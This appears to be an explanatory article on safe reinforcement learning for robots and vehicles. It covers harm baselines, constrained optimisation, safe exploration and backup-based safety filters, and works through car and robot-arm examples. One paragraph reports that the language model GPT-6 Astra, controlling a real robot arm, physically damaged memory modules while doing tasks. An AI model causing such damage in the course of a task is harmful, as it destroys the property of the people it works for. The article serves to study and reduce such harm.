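For the truck, let G be the impact speed. From 60 m away, the default policy stops in time, so a learner that brakes gently and hits the truck at 10 m/s has caused 10 m/s of harm. If the truck appears only 30 m ahead, even firm braking ends in a collision at about 11 m/s, so the learner is responsible only for any impact speed above that.

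Because of the inner maximum, the learner doesn't have to leave a wider margin than the default does, as long as it stays safe. The outer maximum prevents a good result in one situation from cancelling a bad one in another. For example, a policy that brakes better than the default on dry tarmac but worse on ice still causes harm on the ice. To make the comparison fair, the simulator replays each situation under the default policy with the same friction and random disturbances.

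### The rover and the tractor-trailer

Vaskov and colleagues tested the limit in two simulations. In the first, a rover had to drive through a U-shaped corridor on a surface whose grip varied widely from run to run. Its default policy was to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the middle. In the second, a tractor had to park a trailer without knowing the trailer's wheelbase. Its default policy was to brake as hard as possible and keep the wheels at their current angle. The violation measure in this simulation rose with collision speed.

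The experiments deliberately started many episodes in states where the default policy could not avoid a violation. These made up 50% of the rover's starts and 22% of the trailer's. Learners were trained with several kinds of limit, and each was then tested from 20,000 starting positions. The table shows how often each learner stayed safe where the default policy would have, and how often it caused any harm.

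| Limit used in training | Rover: stayed safe | Rover: caused harm | Trailer: stayed safe | Trailer: caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation, easy starts only | 96% | 5% | 94% | 16% |
| Violations no worse than the default's on average | 96% | 6% | 80% | 23% |
| Probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |
| Amount of harm | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |

The limits on harm gave the best results in both simulations, but the best version was different in each. Limiting the probability of harm worked best for the rover. It worked less well for the trailer, where avoiding all harm often required exactly full braking, which a learner that picks its actions partly at random rarely chooses. The second row shows the danger of relying on averages most clearly. A trailer policy could do better than the default on easy starts and worse on others, and it failed in a fifth of the cases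 that the default would have handled safely.

The extra computation added only 5% to the rover's training time and 25% to the trailer's. But a trailer that does worse than simple braking in 11% of runs is far from ready to work in a yard with people in it. The learners also had accidents during training, so the method as tested needs a simulator to keep exploration harmless. Vaskov and colleagues did not compare the method with safety filters, and each simulation contained only one learning vehicle.

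The replay is the hardest part to apply on the road, since nobody can rerun a real encounter with the same ice and the same drivers. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, face the equivalent problem with patients. Their method uses recorded data to estimate how often a treatment leaves patients worse off than a reference treatment would have, then subtracts a penalty for that harm. But no patient receives both treatments at the same moment, so researchers cannot determine from the data how strongly the two outcomes are correlated. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values for the correlation. They tested the method on simulations and HIV treatment data.

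A poor default policy also lowers the standard for the learner. If the default is to brake hard and this would cause the lorry behind to hit the car, an equally bad outcome from the learner would not count as harm under this definition. Vaskov and colleagues acknowledge that a default with evasive steering would keep the car safe in more of the difficult cases.

### Learning the penalty from people

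*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes another approach, which needs no baseline. In its example, a robot pushes a box across a rug and dirties it. The robot learns a penalty for this from human feedback or its own exploration, then plans a new route that takes at most an agreed amount of extra time. People can also move the rug. The method suits damage that is undesirable but tolerable, because the robot may have to cause some of it to learn what to avoid.

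*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a way to reduce the number of questions a robot has to ask. The robot asks mainly about states where its predictions have been wrong, and chooses between forms of feedback such as approval, correction and demonstration according to how much each reveals and how much effort it takes. The method assumes that people answer immediately and accurately, which is reasonable when the robot can wait, but a car three seconds from hitting a truck would have to have learned the answer beforehand.

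### Tests on physical machines

Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 that researchers test side-effect penalties in toy environments first and real ones next. No test of such a penalty on a physical robot or vehicle appears to have been published by December 2026. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) went beyond small grid worlds and found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects, but its environments were still simulated. The rover, the trailer and Anand and Saisubramanian's robots were simulated too.

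Recent work has not settled the choice of baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only negative effects. This combination would overlook the lesser collision with the truck. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an agent's performance detrimental if the result is worse than if nobody had deployed the agent. For a car already in traffic, that standard depends on whether the alternative is a human driver or no driver.

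*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports physical damage from experiments in which the language model GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot arm. One task was to wipe a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue, and another was to carry a cup of water over a second module. The researchers ran each task only once, so they give no failure rate. They did not use an impact penalty, but a tabletop arm would be a sensible place to try one. It can usually hold still without harming anything, so even the ordinary inaction baseline would be safe.

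## Can a machine keep within a limit on harm while it is still learning?

An impact penalty lowers the machine's reward when it causes harm, and the designer has to guess a penalty large enough to change the machine's behaviour but not so large that the machine does nothing. The designer can instead state how much harm is acceptable and have the machine learn the best behaviour within that limit.

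Researchers usually write this problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes the cycle of states, actions and rewards, on the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, a second number that scores harm at each step, and a budget d for it:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

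J_r(π) is the return that policy π earns on average over many episodes. J_c(π) is the average total cost, discounted in the same way.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on harm is better than a fixed penalty for it. Nobody can calculate in advance which penalty will produce a given level of safety, and a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training. A separate measure of harm is also easier to reuse across tasks, since a robot arm should not strike people whatever it is assembling.

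Critics object that the designer still has to write the cost function, and can leave things out of it as easily as out of the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human feedback, just as it can learn rewards.

### Two arms with the same average

Suppose the arm on the production line gets a harm score of 1 for brushing against the fixture and 500 for breaking a worker's hand, with a limit of 0.1 per housing on average. A careful policy brushes the fixture on every tenth housing and never touches anyone. A fast policy never brushes the fixture but breaks a hand once in 5,000 housings, or about every ten eight-hour shifts at one housing a minute. Ignoring discounting, both policies average 0.1 and stay within the limit, so training favors the fast one because it earns more reward.

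Giving a broken hand more weight would make the accident rarer but would not rule it out. Other kinds of limit distinguish the two policies more directly.

| Measure | Careful policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per housing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of housings | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of a cost of 500 | 0 | 1 in 5,000 |

Researchers call the average harm in the worst cases the conditional value at risk, and they call a limit on the chance of severe harm a chance constraint. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require harm to stay below a threshold at every step, during training as well as afterwards. They have in mind machines such as Mars rovers, for which one violation may end the mission even if the average harm is low. Most practical methods, however, limit the average harm.

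### A penalty that adjusts itself

The commonest way to enforce a budget is to turn it back into a penalty, but one that changes during training. The learner maximises

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

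The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". λ rises while the agent is over budget and can fall once the agent is under. The step size α determines how fast λ changes.

Learners that adjust their penalty on harm, λ, as they train usually break the limit before they learn to keep it. Suppose λ starts at 0, the limit is 25, the agent's current policy causes 45 units of harm, and the step size α is 0.01. Then λ rises by α times the excess harm, or 0.2 per round. If a risky shortcut remains worthwhile until λ reaches 1, the agent exceeds the limit for five rounds before it has any reason to stop. After it stops, λ falls only gradually, so the agent is overcautious until λ is low enough to make the shortcut worthwhile again.

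Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this cycle from control engineering. The standard update is an integral controller, which reacts late because it responds to accumulated error. Existing proofs that the method eventually finds a safe policy relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so training could pass through many unsafe policies first. They added two terms, which react to the present excess and to how fast it is rising. In a simulated task where a four-legged robot pressed buttons, this damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations.

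*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same alternation between violations and excessive caution, and finds it worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the multiplier update with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, but tests it only in simulation. Faster control shortens the violations, but it still relies on harm the machine has already caused, so an arm has to hit things before λ can reflect how often it does.

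### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy near the limit, including those in the middle of training. At each update, their algorithm, CPO for short, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within the budget. The new policy has to be close because the estimates use data from the old one. The algorithm's worst-case guarantee is

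$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ is the largest allowed change in the policy. ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action can cause in any one state. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the permitted excess is 1,400 times ε. If one choice can add 0.1 to the expected cost, the guarantee still allows the policy to exceed its budget by 140. In practice the algorithm also approximates the constraint, and *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that the resulting errors force it to take extra steps to recover from violations, which do not always work.

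Researchers tested such methods on different tasks until November 2019, when OpenAI's *Safety Gym* introduced a common set of simulated tests. Three robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards in 18 constrained environments. Ray and colleagues recommended recording the average harm over the whole of training, because a robot whose final policy is safe may have behaved dangerously while learning. CPO did poorly in their results, which were scaled so that the standard algorithm PPO, with no limit on harm, scored 1.

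| Method | Reward at the end | Excess over the limit at the end | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO (a related algorithm) with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The learners with a multiplier almost kept to the limit by the end of training, but gave up at least two thirds of the reward. CPO earned much more reward, but exceeded the limit by more than half as much as a learner trained without one. By default, Safety Gym counts any step with an unsafe contact as 1, so its measure of harm does not distinguish a scrape from a crash.

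### Widening a region known to be safe

All these methods discover where the danger is by running into it. To avoid that, a learner needs some knowledge of the machine before it starts. One approach begins with a small region where the machine is known to be safe and adds neighbouring states as the evidence allows. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this condition for adding a state s:

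$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert \ge h$$

Here s′ is a state already in the region, and l(s′) is an estimate of its safety margin, set low enough that the true margin is very probably higher. L is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between states, and h is the smallest acceptable margin. If the starting region is safe and every state added meets the condition, the whole region stays safe with high probability.

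Suppose the arm presses a housing into its fixture at 10 mm/s, and its sensors show that the force is at least 30 newtons below the level that breaks the part. The designer has to supply L, the most this margin can shrink for each extra mm/s. If L is 5 newtons, any speed up to 16 mm/s is safe. The arm tries 16, measures a margin of at least 25 newtons, and may now go up to 21. But if the margin can actually shrink by 10 newtons per mm/s, the guarantee fails, and the arm may break the part at any speed above 13 mm/s.

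A machine with momentum may be well within its limits and still be unable to avoid a collision. Yang and colleagues therefore define what they call a feasible zone in terms of both states and actions. Their model gives a set of possible next states for each action. An action belongs to the zone only if all of those next states are within the limits and each has at least one action that is also in the zone.

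The zone and the model depend on each other. The machine can collect data only inside the zone, but because similar actions in similar states have similar results, the data narrow the model's predictions just outside the zone as well as inside it. This lets the zone grow. Yang and colleagues prove that the process moves in one direction, towards an equilibrium where the zone is as large as the model allows and the model is as accurate as data from the zone allow. They also prove that the zone could not grow without some assumption of continuity.

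The equilibrium may be much smaller than the region that is safe. Yang and colleagues tested their algorithm on three simulated tasks, with no violations. On the simplest, where the controller accelerates a point along a line, the zone grew to its full possible size in eight rounds. On a pendulum, it stopped at 52% of the full possible size. It reached 96% on a unicycle that moved at constant speed and could avoid an obstacle only by steering, which is encouraging for machines that cannot stop.

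Small errors in prior knowledge made a large difference. In the simplest task, the correct L was 1.73. With L set to 1.90, the learner needed two more rounds, but with 2.00, the zone stopped growing at about 1% of its possible size. Overestimating L is the safe mistake, but it can leave the machine unable to do anything useful.

The method also has to check every combination of state and action. The simplest task had 6,355 combinations, and the worst-case computing time increases eightfold each time that number doubles. If each joint's angle and speed can take ten values, an arm with seven joints has 10¹⁴ states, and more combinations of state and action.

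### A cautious driver on standby

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, an algorithm that learns without mapping the safe region. It starts with a cautious policy, the prior, which performs the task poorly but keeps within the limit on harm. The prior may come from a simulator or recorded data, and it remains available to take over while the agent learns.

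The agent also learns a model of the machine, in the form of several neural networks that each predict the next state. Where the networks disagree, SOOPER treats the model as uncertain. It then estimates the cost of taking action a in state s and letting the prior handle everything afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_{p}\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\right]$$

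The sum runs from state s, σ is the uncertainty at each predicted step, and λ_p sets how much that uncertainty adds to the cost. This makes the estimate pessimistic without searching through every model that fits the data for the worst one, which would take too long. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead approximate the worst case by drawing a finite number of models and enforcing the constraints in all of them together. They tested this in simulation and on a real robot.

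At each step t, SOOPER adds the cost already incurred in the episode to the pessimistic estimate for the agent's proposed action. The machine carries out the action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

and otherwise follows the prior. Imagine a small car with a budget of 10 that has already spent 4. The agent proposes passing close to an obstacle. The expected cost from there on is 3, and the uncertainty adds 2, so the total is 9 and the car proceeds. A moment later, the agent proposes a corner it has never taken at this speed. The expected cost is still 3, but the uncertainty adds 5, for a total of 12, so the prior drives. Safety filters make a similar check with a backup manoeuvre instead of a budget.

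The rule alone would keep harm down, but it would not teach the agent to stop proposing actions that the prior has to override. SOOPER teaches this in simulated episodes inside the learned model. Whenever the rule would call in the prior, the episode ends, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior would have earned from that point. If the estimate is 20, a reckless shortcut that would otherwise earn 50 earns only 20, while a safe detour earns its full 35. The agent learns to take the detour, and there is no multiplier to adjust. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages the agent to plan routes that will improve the model.

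After each real episode, SOOPER refits the model to all the data so far and retrains the agent. As the uncertainty shrinks, the pessimistic estimates fall and the prior takes over less often. In an experiment without the early endings, the agent continued to cause high levels of harm on two tasks, because its training included no signal for when it was relying on the prior.

### What the two theorems prove

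The safety theorem states that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. The performance theorem concerns regret, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best policy that respects the budget. It grows no faster than

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the machine. If Γ grows slowly enough with N, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind often covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor performance during exploration.

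Both theorems assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve, that the machine's behaviour is smooth, and that its true behaviour lies within the model's stated uncertainty. They also require known bounds on how abruptly and how intricately that behaviour can vary. The prior must be safe from the usual starting positions and, from every other state, must cause no more expected harm than the best policy within the harm limit would. This last condition is demanding because the agent will take the machine into states the prior would never have reached.

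The "high probability" in the safety theorem is the probability that the model's uncertainty estimates are right. Even if they are, the theorem limits only the average cost, so the arm that breaks a hand once in 5,000 housings would still satisfy it. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability limits on particular states as future work. Discounting further weakens the guarantee for accidents late in an episode. With γ at 0.99 and 60 decisions a second, a collision after ten seconds counts for about a quarter of a percent of its full cost.

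### The race car and other tests

Wendl and colleagues first trained the prior in simulators that differed from the test conditions, for example in the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. On five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning and performed at least as well as every competing method that also did so. It stayed within the budget even when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands on a scale from −1 to 1, a kind of disturbance that the theorems don't cover.

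These tests measured undiscounted costs, averaged over batches of 128 episodes. That is a reasonable way to check an average, but an accident that happens once in 5,000 episodes would be absent from about 97% of such batches.

The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, controlled at 60 Hz, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its commands and position measurements were delayed. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER stayed within the limit on harm while it learned, and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward. SOOPER also improved safely on a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

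The harm counted for hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so fast collisions counted for more than gentle ones. The car could hit some tyres and still stay within the limit. The published curves show averages over the five repetitions, which could hide a single bad run. Still, the test shows that a learner can improve a fast machine's performance while running on the machine itself, without first exceeding the limit to find out where it is.

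Another experiment compared the prior with a fallback that brakes. A simulated robot that had learned to reach a goal area now had to reach a smaller one. Braking also kept the robot within the budget, but the robot learned more slowly because it learns nothing about how to find the goal while stopped. Two versions that had to learn the task from scratch failed within 200 episodes.

### An emergency stop in any state

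Wachi and colleagues achieve their stricter limit, on every step instead of on the average, with a much stronger assumption about stopping. They give the agent an emergency stop action â that satisfies

$$P(s_1 \mid s, \hat{a}) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The action always returns the machine to its starting state s₁ in one step. A car travelling at 30 m/s could not do this, since it needs about 79 m just to brake. Wendl and colleagues object that such an action can effectively "stop time".

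The rest of the method is more realistic. At each step, the agent may choose only actions whose estimated cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, is below the threshold. If it reaches a state where no action qualifies, it uses the emergency stop and receives a penalty for the action that led there. The penalty is inversely proportional to the uncertainty, so it is small if the stop was probably unnecessary and large if it was clearly needed. The method had no violations in grid worlds and Safety Gym, even during training, but these are simulations, where a single command can provide the required stop.

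Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption natural because people can usually step in during an emergency. They acknowledge that this can be expensive in hazardous surroundings, and suggest that an agent could learn to return to the start by itself, an idea they leave to future work. A person can carry a stranded robot back, but cannot step in before a moving one hits something. SOOPER's prior is a more plausible fallback for a moving machine because it keeps driving, but its guarantee covers only average harm.

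### Learning without resets

SOOPER does not need to stop at any moment, but it learns in episodes. After a certain number of steps, the trial ends and the machine returns to a starting position. This is easy to arrange for a model car in a laboratory, but a chemical plant may run for months without such a break, so a limit on harm per episode means little there. Yang and colleagues do not let the learner break off a task, but they also assume that each run can begin in any chosen state.

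Wendl and colleagues call learning from one continuous run, without resets, a crucial open problem. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) offers a theoretical framework for doing this. Its algorithm, SageDynX, learns unknown dynamics during a single run, with guarantees that it stays safe throughout and ends with a near-optimal policy. An earlier method by Prajapat and colleagues also worked without resets, but it required the machine's dynamics to be known in advance.

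## How does a safety filter decide when to overrule the learner?

A safety filter sits between the learner and the motors. It checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out, and replaces or corrects any that could lead to harm. Most limits in constrained learning apply to average harm, but a filter aims to prevent every violation, even while the learner is untrained. This requires a backup policy and a model of how the machine moves.

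The basic rule is to permit an action only if the backup policy could still bring the machine to rest afterwards. Otherwise, the filter runs the backup.

### Why the rule works

Bastani used induction to prove that this rule keeps a machine safe, showing that the machine starts in a recoverable state and that every step keeps it in one.

At the start, this is easy to arrange, for example by starting the machine at rest. At each later step, one of two things happens:

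- The learner's action leads to another recoverable state. The filter permits it, and the machine is still in a recoverable state.
- The learner's action leads to a state from which the backup would fail. The filter runs the backup from the present state instead. Since the present state is recoverable, the backup has a safe route to rest from here. After one step along this route, the rest of it still leads to safety, so the next state is recoverable too.

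Recoverable states lie within the safety limits, so the machine never breaks a limit. The proof holds for any learner, even an untrained neural network or one that chooses its actions at random.

The filter only has to simulate one manoeuvre from one state, rather than map all safe states, so the work grows in proportion to the number of steps it simulates. If the computer runs out of time, the filter can treat the check as failed and run the backup it has already checked.

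The part of the backup policy that brings the machine to rest can be learned, because the filter simulates it before relying on it. A poor policy makes the filter intervene more often but does not invalidate the proof. Bastani still requires a proven controller for the resting state, such as one that keeps a walking robot upright once it has stopped.

### A car at 20 m/s

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup policy is to brake at 8 m/s². The learner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second. Leaving out any delay in the brakes, the filter calculates the distance the car would need for this action and the stop that follows:

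$$d = vt + \frac{at^2}{2} + \frac{(v + at)^2}{2b}$$

Here v is the present speed, a the proposed acceleration, t its duration and b the braking deceleration. The car would cover 10.25 m while accelerating to 21 m/s and another 27.6 m while braking, or about 38 m in all. With 60 m of free road, the filter permits the action. With 35 m, it blocks the action and brakes at once. Braking from the present speed takes 25 m, so the car could stop 10 m short of the obstacle.

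However, the car does not have to come to a complete stop. After half a second of braking, it is travelling at 16 m/s with 26 m left. Accelerating for the next half-second would need 26.3 m, so the filter would reject that too. Holding the speed at 16 m/s would need only 24 m, so the learner gets control back if it proposes this.

Bastani tested the rule in simulation on a pole balanced on a moving cart. The learner had to drive the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. It trained on runs of 200 steps and stayed safe in runs of that length. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the unfiltered learner drove the cart a good distance, but the pole was almost never within the limit. The filter kept the pole within the limit throughout. A version of the filter whose backup could hold the pole steady near a resting state but not return it to one was also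 safe, but the cart hardly moved.

### Three designs

In their review of backup-based filters, Kim and colleagues compare three designs that use a backup policy in different ways. In their notation, the recoverable set is

$$\mathcal{R} = \{x \in C : \varphi_t(x) \in C \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } \varphi_T(x) \in S_0\}$$

C is the set of states within the safety limits, and S₀ is a set of resting states in which the backup policy can keep the machine indefinitely. φ_t(x) is the state the machine reaches after following the backup policy from x for time t, and T is the time allowed for reaching rest. For the car, S₀ contains the states where it has stopped short of the obstacle.

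A safety filter's filter-inactive set is the set of states in which it leaves the learner's action unchanged. If two filters give the same guarantee, the one with the larger filter-inactive set interferes in fewer states.

Bastani's model predictive shielding accepts or rejects the learner's action as a whole. The filter simulates the learner's policy for one control interval, followed by the backup. It hands control to the backup if the simulated path breaks a limit or doesn't bring the machine to rest.

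Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, made the moment of the switch adjustable. Their filter simulates the learner's policy for various lengths of time, each followed by the backup, and picks the longest that is safe:

$$T_S^* = \max\{T_S \in [0, T_H] : \text{the path that switches to the backup at } T_S \text{ is safe}\}$$

T_H is the furthest ahead that the filter looks for a switching time. The machine commits to the chosen path and follows it unless a later search finds another safe one. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) extends the method so that designers can choose among the safe switching times by a criterion other than which is latest.

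Backup control barrier functions correct the learner's action instead of replacing it. A barrier function h is a number that is positive or zero in states the filter treats as safe and negative elsewhere. The distance to the obstacle would be a poor choice for the car, since it stays positive even when a collision has become inevitable. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, subtract the stopping distance:

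$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where D is the free distance. This is the room that would be left over if the car braked fully now. The filter then finds the acceleration u closest to the learner's proposal that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The constant α limits how fast the car may use up its spare room. For the car, the condition is u ≤ b(αh/v − 1). With 35 m free, h is 10 m. If α is 1 per second, the highest permitted acceleration is −4 m/s², so the filter replaces the proposed acceleration with moderate braking. As h approaches zero, the limit approaches −8 m/s², the hardest the car can brake.

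For the proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s², the three designs would do the following:

| Free road | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper | Backup barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Accelerate as proposed | Accelerate for up to 1.3 s, then brake at 8 m/s² | Accelerate as proposed |
| 35 m | Brake at 8 m/s² | Accelerate for 0.39 s, then brake at 8 m/s² | Brake at 4 m/s² |

The table assumes that gatekeeper can try switching times less than half a second apart. If it could try only multiples of half a second, it would also brake immediately with 35 m free. The barrier function acts earlier than the others but more gently. It starts to reduce the proposed acceleration at 50 m, while model predictive shielding changes nothing until 38 m and then brakes as hard as it can.

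### Needless intervention

All three designs base their safety check on whether the backup would work, even if the learner's own course is harmless. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup" and say it is one cause of needless intervention.

In one simulation, a car drives at 10 m/s along a clear lane. Another vehicle is moving in the next lane, and the lane beyond that is empty. The backup policy is to change to the empty lane. When model predictive shielding finds that the other vehicle will block the lane change if the car continues for one more interval, it makes the car change lanes immediately, although the car could have driven straight on. In the same situation, gatekeeper searches up to six seconds ahead, finds a later moment when the lane change would be safe again, and lets the car continue.

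In another simulation, a robot drives through a narrow hallway with a recess in one wall. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy is to drive into the recess and wait. With model predictive shielding or the barrier function, the robot retreated to the recess whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once, then left and reached the goal.

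The table shows the share of time each filter left the original controller's action unchanged, averaged over five trials. These controllers were conventional, not learners.

| Filter | Hallway | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | 100% |

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the action unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided gatekeeper searches at least one control interval ahead. Model predictive shielding is the special case in which gatekeeper tries only one switching time. They prove the same for the barrier function, except in some states at the edge of the set where it leaves the action unchanged. Trying many switching times takes longer, about 11 ms per decision in the hallway, but testing them in parallel reduced this to 1.3 ms.

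The advantage depends on looking far enough ahead. With a short search or widely spaced switching times, gatekeeper behaves much like model predictive shielding. But a long search relies more on predictions. In the highway example, the filter needs to predict where the other vehicle will be six seconds later and what the learner will do until then. If the learner explores by choosing some actions at random, it has to choose them in advance, or the path it follows will differ from the one the filter checked.

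### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis considers every possible series of actions, so unlike a filter with a single backup policy, it doesn't reject a state that some other manoeuvre would make safe. In its most common form, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, it calculates

$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \min_t \ell(x_t)$$

where ℓ is the safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. For each series of actions from state x, the minimum gives the margin at the worst moment. The maximum picks the series whose worst moment is best. If V(x) is positive, the machine can avoid the danger somehow. The states with positive V form the largest region that any filter could safely permit.

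The standard method calculates V on a grid covering all combinations of the state variables. With 100 values for each variable, three variables give a million grid points and four give 100 million. A quadcopter model with 16 variables would need 10³² points. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

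Chen and colleagues put the practical limit of the grid method at four or five variables. On a car model with three variables, the method took 37 seconds of advance calculation and then 0.5 ms per decision. Their backup barrier function needed no advance calculation and took 5 ms per decision. It follows one path through the space of states instead of tabulating the whole space, so it took only about 33 ms per decision on the 16-variable quadcopter.

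A good backup policy can recover most of the safe region that the narrower check gives up. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on a car that had to stay in its lane. When the backup steered back towards the centre at a set speed, the safe region was clearly smaller than the one from reachability analysis. When it slowed to a stop and used a more aggressive controller, the two regions were almost identical. However, reachability analysis can also account for another vehicle behaving in the worst possible way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles this badly, and in a test with two aircraft they assumed that the other aircraft would hold its course.

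Newer methods make reachability usable in more cases. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on the robot's own graphics processor. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) trained neural networks to approximate V for problems with up to 80 dimensions. They used the resulting filter to keep a remote-controlled car from colliding on tracks that were not used in training.

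But a network that approximates V can overestimate or underestimate how safe a state is. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that when obstacles are arranged in rare ways, such a network may label unsafe states as safe without any sign of error. They designed their network so that its remaining errors underestimate safety, and report markedly fewer collisions than comparable methods on a simulated quadcopter.

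### The same car on a wet road

Bastani's proof assumes that the filter has an exact model of how the machine moves and where the obstacles are. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², but the filter's model still uses 8 m/s². With 35 m free, the filter blocks acceleration and brakes at once, as its rule requires. But the car needs 40 m to stop on the wet road, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

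The filter made its mistake before it braked, because on the wet road the car was no longer in a recoverable state at 35 m and the induction argument did not apply. If the learner had proposed holding its speed there, the filter would have allowed it for another half-second, since its model predicted that the car needed exactly 35 m to do this and then stop. The car would then have crashed at about 12 m/s.

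Both braking figures are ordinary. A vehicle's maximum deceleration is roughly 9.8 m/s² times the friction coefficient between tyre and road. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical coefficients of 0.7 to 0.9 on dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 on wet roads and 0.2 to 0.4 on ice.

The simplest remedy is to assume the worst case. If the filter always assumed braking of 5 m/s², it would permit the half-second of acceleration only with at least 54 m free, instead of 38 m. On a dry road, it would needlessly refuse whenever the free distance fell between the two. On ice, where braking may reach only 3 m/s², the car would need 84 m, so the filter would still permit crashes.

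A filter can also start with a wide range of possible values for uncertain quantities, such as mass and air resistance, and narrow it while the machine runs. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) simulated a quadcopter that was about 59% heavier than its model specified. An ordinary backup barrier function intervened too late, and the quadcopter sank below its minimum height. Their version estimates the uncertain quantities in flight and calculates a guaranteed bound on the error of each estimate. It then reduces the permitted region by the largest effect those errors could have on the backup manoeuvre. With this version, the quadcopter stayed within its limits, and the extra margins shrank as the estimates improved.

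If the car's braking deceleration could be anywhere from 5 to 8 m/s², the filter would have to allow 40 m for an immediate stop from 20 m/s. If measurements narrowed the range to between 7 and 8 m/s², about 29 m would be enough.

The guarantee still holds only if the true values lie within the initial range and stay constant. The extra margins can be so large that no action satisfies the filter. In that case, Daş and colleagues' method switches to the backup policy, which has to work for every value in the range.

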